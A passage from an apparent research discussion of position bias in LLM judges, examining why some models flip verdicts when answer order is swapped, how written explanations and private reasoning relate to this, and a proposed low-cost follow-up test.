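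Written explanations seem more likely to account for the weak order effects. Writing about both answers before choosing could make a judge compare their content, much as rating both responses may have stopped the HelpSteer2 annotators from taking the first acceptable one. The five newer models with weak order effects all wrote explanations, usually 90 to 540 tokens long. Two of them, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, also reasoned privately before replying, and they changed the fewest verdicts when the answers were swapped. The probability-only models and Haiku 4.5 wrote no explanation.

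Models that write explanations are not always less swayed by order. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o wrote explanations and were still swayed, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered with one letter and was not swayed much. DeepSeek may have generated hidden reasoning first, but *BayesJudge* doesn't report whether it did. Writing an explanation might therefore help only a model that is already good at comparing answers.

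Most likely, several causes combined. Haiku 4.5 seems to have an unusually strong preference for the second position, and close pairs and a one-letter reply gave it little reason or opportunity to overcome that preference. An easy test would be to give Haiku 4.5 and Haiku 5.5 the same 1,000 pairs, with and without the instruction and with and without an explanation. Sending every prompt twice in each order would take 32,000 verdicts. At the price Lukassen and colleagues paid for Haiku 5.5, that would cost about $10, or somewhat more because news articles make long prompts.

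Some of the variation comes from the prompts. A cue tended to change the verdicts of language models and probability-only models on the same prompts, with a correlation of 0.95. In the order test, a 2026 language model and a probability-only model were each about twice as likely to flip on a prompt when the other did. These prompts may be difficult, or changing them may have altered more than the experimenters intended. Lukassen and colleagues note that only human verdicts on the same items could settle this, and they did not collect any.
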